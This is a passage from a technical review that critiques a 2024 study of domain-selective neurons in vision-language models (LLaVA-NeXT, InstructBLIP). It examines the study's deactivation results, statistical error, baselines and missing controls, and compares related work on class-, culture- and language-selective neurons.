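| | projector | 84.1 | 34.8 | 35.9 | 74.7 | 54.2 |
| | language model | 83.6 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 75.4 | 48.3 |
| | all modules | 84.1 | 31.8 | 33.5 | 75.0 | 50.2 |

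Switching off the domain-selective neurons in all modules lowers the 7B LLaVA-NeXT's score by 4.0 points on remote sensing and 2.2 on documents, leaves its medical score unchanged, and raises its driving score by 3.6 points. InstructBLIP loses 2.6 points on driving but gains 2.5 on common scenes and 2.8 on medical images. Huo and colleagues describe the drops of 4.0 and 2.6 points as great, and conclude that deactivation causes no sharp decrease in some domains. They leave the rise in driving for future work.

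Switching off all of a domain's neurons lowers the score in nine of the fifteen comparisons across the three models and raises it in six. Remote sensing is the only domain where the score falls in every model, by 4.0, 1.1 and 4.0 points. The largest change in the table is also in remote sensing, where the 13B model drops from 54.2 to 48.3 when only the domain's neurons in its language model are switched off. Switching off those in the encoder and projector as well brings the score back up to 50.2.

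The abstract reports a "10% change of accuracy at most", and the version that Huo and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2024 keeps that figure. No score in the tables changes by 10 points, so the limit is correct but loose if it refers to percentage points. It is too low if it refers to relative change. The 7B model's score on remote sensing falls by 9.4 per cent of its original value, but InstructBLIP's score on driving falls by 12.6 per cent, and the highest driving score in the 7B LLaVA-NeXT is 19 per cent above the original.

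### From a large shift to under-use

Since accuracy moved so little, Huo and colleagues looked at what deactivation did inside the models. They compared the hidden states of the last layer, from which a model computes its next word, before and after deactivation (H_n and H_d):

d = ‖H_n − H_d‖ / ‖H_n‖

The double bars stand for length, so a deviation d of 50 per cent means that the vectors moved by half their own length. For comparison, Huo and colleagues also switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the deviations in per cent, with one column for each set of neurons they switched off:

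| Model | Image domain | Random choice | Vision encoder | Projector or Q-Former | Language model | All modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Common | 8.41 | 17.19 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 17.19 |
| | Medical | 18.90 | 30.98 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 30.98 |
| | Driving | 16.04 | 35.74 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 35.74 |
| | Document | 21.81 | 46.75 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 46.75 |
| | Remote sensing | 32.76 | 49.90 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 49.90 |
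| InstructBLIP | Common | 5.13 | 2.44 | 2.93 | 6.84 | 8.00 |
| | Medical | 8.15 | 17.93 | 11.61 | 12.13 | 24.84 |
| | Driving | 8.57 | 5.33 | 6.95 | 9.62 | 12.77 |
| | Document | 14.85 | 26.11 | 14.58 | 7.80 | 29.04 |
| | Remote sensing | 9.91 | 23.76 | 6.52 | 11.98 | 26.58 |

Their argument has four steps:

1. The selective neurons carry information about the image's domain.
2. Setting them to zero moves the last hidden states a long way, by up to 50 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT and 29 per cent in InstructBLIP.
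3. Accuracy hardly changes.
4. Therefore the language model does not take full advantage of the domain information, and its internal representations are highly generalised.

They add that this may limit how well the assistants handle unfamiliar kinds of image.

The conclusion follows only if a long shift means that the model has lost something its answers could have used, and the length of a shift doesn't show that. Suppose the final vector has length 10 and a component of 2 along the direction that favours "no" over "yes". A shift of length 5 at right angles to that direction is a 50 per cent deviation but leaves "no" ahead, while a shift of length 2.1 directly against it is only a 21 per cent deviation but changes the answer to "yes". Lengthening the vector by half is also a 50 per cent deviation, and leaves the ranking of the words unchanged.

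The deviation also depends on which sequence positions H covers, and the paper does not specify them. If H covers every position, more than two thousand of its vectors in LLaVA-NeXT belong to image tokens. The model computes its answer from the last position, and no later layer uses the final layer's output at the image positions, so those vectors could change by any amount without changing the answer. They would still reflect changes in earlier layers, some of which do reach the last position, but the measure doesn't separate these from the changes that don't.

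### Where the shift comes from

In LLaVA-NeXT the whole shift comes from the vision encoder. The "all modules" column equals the encoder's column to the second decimal place in every domain. The projector's neurons contribute 0.0 per cent and the language model's between 0.01 and 0.10 per cent. But the conclusion is about the language model, and in the table its selective neurons have almost no influence on its own final state. Removing them could therefore reveal very little about how well the model uses the information they carry.

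Switching off random neurons moved the state by 8 to 33 per cent, hundreds of times more than switching off the language model's selective neurons did, but the random set was drawn from all the modules, including the encoder. The fair comparison is with the selective neurons in the "all modules" column, which moved the state 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as random ones in LLaVA-NeXT and 1.5 to 3.0 times as far in InstructBLIP. Some of that difference comes from the selection method, because a neuron chosen for firing often on aerial photographs will change the vectors for aerial photographs more than an average neuron does, whatever it represents.

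The number of encoder neurons removed also seems to matter a good deal. In LLaVA-NeXT, the deviations caused by randomly deactivating neurons rise in the same order as the encoder's neuron counts, from 8.41 per cent for common scenes (65 neurons) to 32.76 per cent for remote sensing (465 neurons). Deactivating the selective neurons gives the same order, except that driving and medical images swap places. The larger shift for remote sensing than for common scenes is therefore largely to be expected, since about seven times as many neurons were removed.

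The two tables are also inconsistent on the paper's main result. Switching off only the encoder's remote-sensing neurons leaves LLaVA-NeXT with an accuracy of 42.1 per cent and a deviation of 49.90. Switching off the other modules' neurons as well lowers accuracy to 38.5 per cent but leaves the deviation at 49.90. So 3.6 of the 4.0 points of lost accuracy come with no measurable change in the hidden state. Either very small changes in the vectors decide many answers, which would undermine the deviation as a measure of lost information, or the accuracy figures vary for reasons unrelated to the neurons.

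InstructBLIP fits the argument better, because switching off the language model's selective neurons changes its final state by 7 to 12 per cent. But accuracy also rises in all five domains, by 0.4 to 4.5 points. If the model ignored the information in those neurons, accuracy should have stayed level. The rise would mean that the neurons were slightly harmful, or that the undisturbed run differed from the others in some other way.

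### The driving scores

The projector's effect on driving questions is the clearest sign of trouble in the evaluation. Removing the projector's 13 driving neurons from LLaVA-NeXT changed the hidden state by 0.0 per cent, yet the score rose from 20.6 to 24.2, a net gain of 18 correct answers on 500 questions.

Random variation in the generated answers is unlikely to be the cause. With the projector's neurons off, the scores in the other four domains were unchanged to a tenth of a point, which suggests that the assistant always gives the same answer to the same question. Three of the four altered runs on driving also scored exactly 24.2, although the hidden state had not changed in one of them and had changed by 36 per cent in another. The undisturbed driving score of 20.6 is the outlier, and it is identical to the undisturbed score of a different model, InstructBLIP.

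The simplest explanation is that the undisturbed run on driving used a different setting, or that its score is an error. If the true score were 24.2, the altered runs would differ from it by 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 points, and driving would look much like the medical column. This is an inference from the pattern of the figures, and Huo and colleagues offer no explanation. Until someone repeats the run, the rise is poor evidence that an assistant does better on road scenes without its driving neurons.

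### How far chance can move a score

A score on a few hundred questions is an estimate, and a different sample of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of that difference, when each answer is right or wrong:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For LLaVA-NeXT on remote sensing, p = 0.425 and n = 500, so the standard error is √(0.425 × 0.575 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 38.2 to 46.8. The score with all the neurons off, 38.5, is just inside this interval.

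There may have been more than 500 questions. LingoQA, which set the size of the other evaluation sets, has 1,000 question-and-answer pairs for its 500 questions. With 500 questions marked right or wrong, every score would be a multiple of 0.2, and 42.5 is not. The medical column also contains 34.3, 34.4 and 34.5, and three scores that close together require at least 667 questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error at 42.5 per cent is 1.6 points.

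The 13B model seems to have been tested on far fewer questions. Its scores for common scenes, medical images and remote sensing take nine different values, and each matches a whole number of correct answers out of 201. On remote sensing, 54.2 per cent would be 109 correct answers and 48.3 per cent would be 97. If each set had 201 questions, the standard error at 54.2 per cent is 3.5 points, and the largest change in the paper is a difference of twelve correct answers.

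Comparing two runs takes a further step, because both runs answer the same questions. Miller recommends comparing them question by question, since a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. The standard error of the difference is then

SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ·SE_A·SE_B)

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of answers. If ρ is zero, the error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of a single score. If ρ is one half, the two are equal. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the two are roughly equal on many benchmarks. An assistant and a copy of it with 0.6 per cent of its neurons missing probably agree more often than two separate models do, so for this study Wang's rule is likely to overstate the error.

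By that rule, the 4.0-point fall on remote sensing is 2.6 standard errors if there were 1,000 questions and 1.8 if there were 500, against a conventional threshold of 1.96. The fall may well be real, but it is one of the two largest among fifteen comparisons, and the largest of many differences tends to overstate the true effect. The 13B model's fall of 5.9 points is 1.7 standard errors. Most of the other changes are smaller than two points. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, a two-point gap between models is frequently within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

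For driving, the formula probably underestimates the error. The 500 questions cover only 100 clips, five per clip, and a model that misreads a clip may get several of its questions wrong. Miller recalculated the error for three benchmarks with grouped questions and found it was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the ordinary figure.

Without new runs, Huo and colleagues could have counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If 70 of 1,000 remote-sensing answers had gone wrong and 30 had become right, the net loss of 40 correct answers would be about four standard errors. If 220 had gone wrong and 180 had become right, the same loss would be about two. The paper reports only totals, which are the same in both cases.

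### Scores with little room to fall

Deactivating neurons can lower a score only if the intact model was doing better than it could without using the image. On medical questions, LLaVA-NeXT barely was. It scored 34.4 per cent, which is within the interval of 27.4 to 34.8 that Zhang and colleagues report for a language model that scored 30.8 without the images. So even if deactivation had removed all information from the X-rays and pathology slides, the score might have dropped by only about four points. The questions are answerable, since GPT-4 scored 89.3 per cent when Zhang and colleagues gave it the figures' original captions instead of the images.

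InstructBLIP scored 28.1 per cent on the same questions, which is lower than the score of about 30 per cent from always choosing "B". Every deactivation raised its score, to between 30.9 and 32.6 per cent. At scores this low, a slight change in which letter a model favours can produce such a rise. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 30.4 to 26.6 per cent when only the option labels changed, from upper-case to lower-case letters.

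Remote sensing has a similar floor, because the most common answer in the aerial collection, "no", makes up 37.7 per cent of all answers, according to Lobry and colleagues. LLaVA-NeXT falls from 42.5 to 38.5, close to what always answering "no" would score if the sample had the same mix of answers. InstructBLIP starts below that level, at 34.7. Lobry and colleagues also trained a network on the benchmark and then gave it a randomly chosen image with each question. It still scored 73.8 per cent, against 83.2 with the right images. A network trained on the benchmark can thus get most of its score from the question alone, so accuracy on this benchmark is a weak measure of how much a model uses the picture.

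The low scores on driving questions probably have more to do with the style of the answers than with the road scenes. Marcu and colleagues measured 49.4 per cent for an earlier LLaVA given a single frame, more than twice the 20.6 per cent in the 2024 study. They tuned their judge to human answers that average 17.2 words, whereas Huo and colleagues' prompt asked LLaVA-NeXT for a single word or phrase. If the judge marked down short answers for their form, the score would only weakly reflect anything the neurons contribute to understanding the scene.

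LLaVA-NeXT scores well above guessing only on common scenes and documents, so a loss of ability would show only there. With the neurons switched off, the 7B model lost 1.4 points on common scenes and 2.2 on documents, while the 13B model gained 0.5 and 0.3.

### The missing comparisons

Huo and colleagues report a random control for the hidden states but not for accuracy, which the conclusion depends on. If switching off 2,605 randomly chosen neurons also lowered remote-sensing accuracy by four points, the reported fall would reflect general damage to the network. If it did not lower accuracy, the reported fall would be evidence that the remote-sensing neurons matter, and the under-use argument would be weaker for the domain where the effect is largest.

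They also did not test cross-domain deactivation, so it is unclear whether the 4.0 points are specific to remote sensing. Such a test would need careful interpretation because the neuron sets of different domains overlap. Both comparisons are feasible in models of this kind. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) switches off the neurons for one culture and tests on every culture, and *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compares against both random neurons and unrelated tasks.

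A third gap is that Huo and colleagues give no accuracy with the larger sets from the 5 per cent cutoff switched off, although that cutoff yields six times as many remote-sensing neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's language model. If the language model holds the same information in many neurons, removing a few would change little, and a large effect might appear only when many more are removed. The model may also compensate for small losses, so it could rely heavily on the information even if accuracy barely changes when a small set is switched off.

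Setting neurons to zero is only one way to remove them. Researchers also replace a neuron's activation with its average or with its value on an unrelated input, and these methods can damage a model to different degrees. Replacing the activation with its value from a road scene while the model processes an aerial photograph would better test whether the model uses domain information, because it would supply the wrong domain information instead of none.

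### Neurons that rarely fire

Many of the zeroed neurons may have had no effect partly because the entropy score does not account for how often a neuron fires. A neuron that fires on one aerial token in 10,000 and nothing else gets the best possible score, yet setting it to zero changes only that token. If the unpublished activation threshold was low, the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest scores could include many that are almost always silent, and removing them would change neither the hidden state nor the answers. This is an inference, but it would explain the zeros for the projector. Publishing the selected neurons' firing rates would be enough to check it.

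A rough calculation shows that the language-model figures for LLaVA-NeXT are unusually small. If all of the language model's 352,256 neurons contributed equally to the final vector, in unrelated directions, removing k of them would shift the vector by about √(k / 352,256) of its length. For InstructBLIP's 1,419 remote-sensing neurons, the estimated shift is about 6 per cent and the measured shift is 12 per cent. The estimate is within a factor of three of the measured value in all five of InstructBLIP's domains. For the 2,120 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT, the estimate is nearly 8 per cent, but the measured shift is 0.02 per cent, which is less than the estimate for removing a single neuron.

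Rare firing could explain a gap that large only if the selected neurons almost never fired. The neurons may instead have had open gates but value factors close to zero, so they counted as active but contributed almost nothing. Or the procedure that set neurons to zero may not have been applied to the language model when Huo and colleagues measured the hidden states. The accuracy table gives some support to a fault of this kind, because switching off the same neurons changed the score by 0.8 points on common scenes and 1.5 on remote sensing, more than a shift of 0.01 or 0.02 per cent would suggest.

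### What the results can support

Huo and colleagues are cautious in their abstract, writing only that current models "may not fully utilize" domain information. They acknowledge that both assistants pass images through a projector into the language model, so the findings may not hold for models that feed image features directly into the language model's layers. They also list as a limitation that little is known about how the domain information is "conveyed and ignored" between layers. This wording takes for granted that the language model ignores the information, which the deactivation was supposed to establish. They do not list the missing random control for accuracy, the sampling error or the low starting scores as limitations.

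The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the model can lose these vision-encoder neurons with little effect on these benchmarks. In the 7B LLaVA-NeXT, zeroing fewer than 500 of the encoder's 98,304 neurons changed the final hidden states by 17 to 50 per cent, but no score moved by more than 0.9 points outside driving, where the baseline score is doubtful. The language model may not use what these neurons contribute, as Huo and colleagues believe. But other encoder neurons may supply the same information, or the questions may not depend on it. Counting buildings, for example, does not require recognising that the photograph is aerial. Choosing between these explanations requires measuring what the vectors contain as they pass through the model, which deactivation does not do.

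Remote sensing is the only domain where all three models lost accuracy when their selective neurons were switched off, which counts against the argument that they under-use domain information. Two of the models lost four points, from scores at most 17 points above what always answering "no" would get. If a control that switched off random neurons confirmed this loss, that would suggest that the models rely on some of their remote-sensing neurons.

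## The view that selective neurons need not matter to the answer

Huo and colleagues found that switching off the selective neurons changed accuracy little, and concluded that the language model under-uses domain information. This conclusion assumes that a neuron which fires mostly on X-rays helps to answer questions about X-rays. If it doesn't, switching it off would leave accuracy unchanged however well the model used the image, so the experiment could not test for under-use. Researchers have disputed this assumption since 2018, first for image classifiers and later for language models and vision-language assistants.

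### Class-selective units in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Many of its units respond much more strongly to one class than to the others, and it's tempting to explain the network by listing what its units respond to. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether these units matter more than the rest. They gave each unit a selectivity index:

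selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error grew.

In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, almost no relationship. In a network trained on small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, removing highly selective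 units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but found that it can sharply lower accuracy on particular classes. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class.

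A test of a selective unit therefore has to measure performance on the kind of input the unit is selective for. Huo and colleagues tested each domain's neurons on that domain's questions, but each domain score is itself an average. The remote-sensing score combines several types of question, so it could hide the effect of a neuron that matters only for roads, much as an average hid the effect of the bed unit.

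Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that removing units from a finished network can mislead, because other units may carry the same information. They therefore manipulated selectivity during training, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity index)

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an α of −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. In a 20-layer network trained on the ten-class photographs, discouraging selectivity cut it by a factor of about 20 and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25 per cent at the highest.

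They also checked whether the networks had merely spread the selectivity across combinations of units, where the index would miss it. They searched for the combination of units with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew.

These results show that a classifier can learn its task without class-selective units, but not that an ordinary network, which has such units, could lose all of them without harm. They also concern classes, which are the classifier's possible answers, whereas an image domain is a property of the input.

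Later work on language models has found similar redundancy. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), a probe used the 9,216 neurons of BERT, an older language model, to recognise text written by other AI models. It was 98.8 per cent accurate on text from GPT-4. Replacing the 53 to 92 neurons selected as most useful with their average values lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, compared with 0.01 for random neurons, because thousands of others carried the same information. The replacement had little effect for five of the six text generators and lowered accuracy by about one point for the sixth. However, a probe that uses every neuron may draw on copies of the information that BERT itself never uses.

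A neuron's importance can also depend on the size of the model. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) removed neurons that respond to the agent of a sentence, the one who performs the action, and then trained the models further to identify such roles. The two smaller models became 1.9 and 2.9 per cent worse at finding agents, while the two larger ones became 1.9 and 14.4 per cent better. Removing the neurons that respond to expressions of time reduced performance at every size.

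### Culture-selective neurons in three assistants

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, by Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, is the study most similar to the 2024 experiment, but it looks for neurons selective for cultures instead of image domains. It uses CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs from 39 country-language pairs, such as Kenya and Swahili. The researchers pooled the Indian pairs, the Indonesian pairs and the Spanish-speaking pairs, which left 25 cultures. They asked every question in English so that neurons that merely respond to Japanese text would not be counted as selective for Japan.

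They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on the language model Mistral instead of Vicuna. They used about half of the questions (5,178) to find the neurons and the other half (5,196) to test them. During the search, they recorded activity only in the language model, and only on questions that the multimodal model answered correctly.

For each culture, they switched off 1 per cent of the language model's neurons (about 5,300 in Qwen2.5-VL) and measured accuracy on that culture (own-culture deactivation) and on each of the others (cross-culture deactivation). As a control, they switched off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. This design includes both accuracy comparisons missing from the 2024 study.

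The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, for two ways of choosing the neurons. The gap is the own-culture change minus the cross-culture change, so a large negative gap means the neurons matter mainly for their own culture.

| Assistant | Random neurons | Entropy score, own culture | Entropy score, other cultures | Gap | Margin score, own culture | Margin score, other cultures | Gap |
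|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.19 | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.05 | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.88 |
| Pangea-7B | +1.02 | −0.74 | −0.37 | −0.38 | −4.33 | −0.72 | −3.61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | −0.50 | −4.43 | −4.44 | +0.01 | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.76 |

When neurons were chosen by the entropy score, switching off those for the culture under test had almost the same effect as switching off those for another culture. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy rose slightly in both cases.

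In the LLaVA-NeXT row, removing a culture's entropy-selected neurons lowered the score on that culture by 4.43 points and on other cultures by 4.44, while removing random neurons lowered it by only 0.50. The selected neurons therefore matter to the assistant in general, though a comparison with random neurons alone would have made them look culture-specific. The 4.0 points that a closely related assistant lost on remote sensing in the 2024 study could be just as unspecific.

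### Why the margin score selects different neurons

Zhao and colleagues proposed the margin score, which they call Contrastive Activation Margin. For each neuron, they find the culture with the highest activation probability, P₁, and the runner-up, P₂:

margin = P₁ − P₂

A neuron counts only towards its top culture, and for each culture they select the 1 per cent of neurons with the largest margins. Four invented neurons, with image domains in place of cultures, show how this differs from the entropy score.

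| Activation probability | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on aerial photographs, 2% on each other domain | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 3% on aerial photographs, 0.2% on each other domain | 0.81 | 0.028 |
| 60% on aerial photographs and on road scenes, 2% elsewhere | 0.90 | 0 |
| 80% on aerial photographs, 50% on each other domain | 1.59 | 0.30 |

The first two neurons have the same entropy, but the one that fires more often has a margin ten times larger, and removing it is more likely to change an answer. A neuron shared equally by two domains has low entropy but a margin of zero. The neuron that fires on 80 per cent of aerial tokens and half of all others has the largest margin of the four, though its entropy is close to the maximum of 1.61. The margin score can therefore select neurons that fire often in every domain, and the cross-culture test is needed to rule out that they also affect answers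 in all of them.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the difference between a neuron's activation probability for one culture and its average over all cultures. It gave gaps of −3.33 in Qwen2.5-VL and −2.86 in Pangea. Most of the improvement over entropy therefore comes from comparing absolute firing rates, and the runner-up rule adds less.

Part of the entropy score's failure may come from how Zhao and colleagues applied it. A neuron has one entropy value for all 25 cultures, which does not indicate the culture it prefers. They dropped the neurons that rarely fire, kept a pool of those with the lowest entropies, at most 5 per cent of the total, and then chose from that pool the neurons that fire most often on each culture. A neuron's activation probability varied little between cultures, with an average standard deviation of only 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The neurons chosen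 for Kenyan photographs are therefore probably much the same as those chosen for Norwegian ones, which would explain why deactivating a culture's own neurons did as much damage as deactivating another culture's. Huo and colleagues compared five kinds of image that differ far more than photographs of different countries do, so their entropy-selected sets should overlap less. The culture result shows that models don't always need their low-entropy neurons, but it doesn't establish that the neurons Huo and colleagues found in 2024 were unnecessary.

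The study also reports that switching off random neurons in Qwen2.5-VL changed 4.7 per cent of answers, though accuracy moved by only 0.19 points. Switching off a culture's margin-selected neurons changed 12.6 per cent of answers about that culture and 4.3 per cent of answers about others. Switching off its entropy-selected neurons changed 4.6 per cent of answers about that culture, no more than switching off random ones did.

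With more than 5,000 test questions, the standard error of an overall score is about 0.7 points, so the losses of 5.5 and 4.3 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Results for single cultures are much less certain. Most have only 100 to 200 test questions, and with 100 questions at 60 per cent accuracy, the standard error is nearly 5 points. When Zhao and colleagues split India into six languages, deactivating the Marathi neurons raised accuracy on the Marathi questions by 4.0 points, or four answers out of 101.

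The margin score worked poorly in LLaVA-NeXT, where the gap of −0.76 is about one standard error. The model may have few neurons that distinguish cultures. Only 148 of its neurons had activation probabilities that varied between cultures by more than their own average, compared with about 65,000 in Qwen2.5-VL and 51,000 in Pangea. LLaVA-NeXT is also the closest of the three to the model in the 2024 study, so the margin score's success in the other two may not carry over to that model.

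### Language neurons that matter less than random ones

The entropy score came from research on languages, where it has met the same criticism. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested it on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with multiple-choice benchmarks in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They set the neurons it selected for each language to zero, then did the same with an equal number of random neurons and with neurons chosen by their own method. The table gives the accuracy on each language, in per cent, after they set that language's neurons to zero.

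| Language | Intact model | Entropy-selected neurons off | Random neurons off | CRANE neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 34.8 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 34.1 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| Vietnamese | 37.2 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 22.3 |

In all three languages, removing the entropy-selected neurons did less harm than removing random ones. If the same held for image domains, accuracy would stay level after deactivation because the model can easily do without the selected neurons.

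CRANE selects neurons by their contribution to the model's output. Le and Li start from the score of the output and pass it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it, so that the total stays constant. Each neuron ends up with a relevance value for each input. They then look for neurons whose relevance in one language is concentrated in a few inputs, using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a few extreme values:

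kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Disabling the neurons that CRANE selected for Vietnamese lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 14.9 points, to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. It also lowered English accuracy by 10.6 points and Chinese by 6.5, so these neurons are necessary for Vietnamese but not specific to it. Disabling the neurons selected for Chinese lowered Chinese accuracy less than disabling random neurons did. Le and Li tested one model family and three languages.

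Le and Li's results for the entropy score also conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who introduced it. Tang and colleagues found that removing the Chinese neurons from the largest LLaMA-2 sharply lowered the ratings of Chinese answers, while removing random neurons barely changed them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Le and Li found that removing the Chinese neurons raised the rating of open-ended Chinese answers from 2.37 to 2.67 out of ten. The difference may come from model size or from details of the selection, but neither study shows which.

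### Languages separate and school subjects do not

A neuron's preference for a domain may be a good guide to whether the model needs that neuron for some kinds of domain, and a poor guide for others. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared two kinds of domain in three text models, which have 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 939,008 neurons in total. The first was four groups of school and academic subjects: quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The second was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

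For each neuron they measured M_d, its average activation on domain d, ignoring the sign, and calculated the share of its activity that each domain accounts for:

share_d = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)

A neuron with no preference has a 25 per cent share for each domain. M_d uses the product of the neuron's gate and value, which avoids a weakness of the activation counts in the 2024 study.

No neuron in any of the models had more than 60 per cent of its activity on one subject, and for 99 per cent of neurons the largest share was 38.8 per cent or less. For languages and code, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons exceeded 60 per cent. Even without neurons devoted to one subject, a linear probe could identify the subject of a question from the models' vectors with over 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four equally common subjects.

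They then switched off the 2 per cent of neurons that most favoured each domain and subtracted the damage done by switching off an equal number of random neurons. For languages and code, they measured damage as the rise in the model's average prediction error per token, in nats. Removing a domain's neurons raised the error on that domain by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, and barely changed the error on other domains (−0.012, −0.060 and 0.006). A rise of 3.37 nats means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls to about a thirtieth of what it was.

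Armstrong and colleagues selected these neurons by activity alone, and for languages and code, preference and need coincided closely. These results count against any general claim that preference is unrelated to need.

For subjects, the paper measures damage in accuracy and describes the results as "flat", meaning that removing a subject's neurons hurts all subjects about equally. Its figures support this less clearly. On average, removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 points beyond the random control, and on the other subjects by 3 to 8 points. Removing the elementary-science neurons damaged every subject, which inflates the averages, but the loss was still up to 2.4 times as large on the neurons' own subject. Weakly selective neurons can thus matter a good deal, and somewhat more to the subject they are selective for.

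A neuron's label may also be misleading about its function. When Armstrong and colleagues switched off the code neurons and gave the models 150 mathematical word problems written in English, accuracy fell by 16 to 24 points more than when they switched off random neurons. Switching off the English neurons reduced accuracy less in all three models. Similarly, neurons selected for aerial photographs might help with counting in any picture, but a test using only aerial photographs could not show this.

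Armstrong and colleagues explain the contrast by the training data, arguing that separable neurons form only where the data was already separate at the level of tokens. Chinese text and computer code consist of largely different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts some neurons while leaving those used for code mostly alone. Questions about biology and physics use the same English words and sentence structures, so training on either one adjusts the same neurons.

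The account fits their results, but they did not test it directly by training models on data with different degrees of overlap. The two sets of domains also differ in what the model has to produce. The language test scores the prediction of Chinese text, so the model needs neurons that help write Chinese. The subject test scores the choice of an answer letter, and the letters are the same for every subject. The Spanish and Chinese neurons lay mainly in the final layers, next to the output, so some of the separation may reflect different output vocabularies more than different inputs. The preprint is also unfinished. One entry in its reference list reads "Title to be filled in", and its subject questions add up to 1,050, not the stated 1,017.

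### Do image domains behave like languages or like subjects?

Whether the 2024 deactivation test was fair depends partly on which of these two patterns medical and aerial images follow. If they are like languages, the model should have neurons that are necessary for X-rays and little else, and an activity score should find many of them. If they are like subjects, the domain will be easy to read from the model's vectors, but switching off the neurons selective for it will do little harm specific to that domain.

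The appearance of the images favours comparing image domains with languages. A patch of a chest X-ray rarely looks like a patch of a street scene. Huo and colleagues plotted the image vectors from CLIP's encoder in two dimensions and found that the five domains formed separate clusters. The domains therefore differ at the input at least as clearly as two subjects taught in English.

The language model's task looks more like the subject case, because its questions and answers are in English for every domain. InstructBLIP's language model learned only from text, where aerial photography is a subject like any other, so the process that Armstrong and colleagues describe could not have formed separate neurons in it for X-rays or aerial photographs.

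If their account is right, the most detachable neurons should be in the vision encoder, which processes the raw differences between images, and the language model should hold few of them. That depends on the encoder having seen enough images of each kind in training, and X-rays are probably scarce among the captioned pictures CLIP learned from. The culture study offers only indirect evidence, because its photographs are everyday scenes that look broadly alike and its questions are all in English. Its cultures are therefore closer to school subjects than to languages, and the entropy score found nothing specific to them. But the margin score found neurons worth 4 to 5 points to their own culture in two of the three assistants, so even domains that resemble subjects can have some neurons of their own.

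Researchers could deactivate the neurons selective for one domain, then test the model on that domain and on the others. Doing this separately for the encoder and the language model, on benchmarks where scores are high enough to fall, would help show which pattern the 2024 assistants follow.

### Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer

Defenders of neuron-level specialisation can reply that the entropy score is to blame for the failures, and that a better score does find neurons that matter. The margin score is some evidence for this. Stronger evidence comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which studied six text models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

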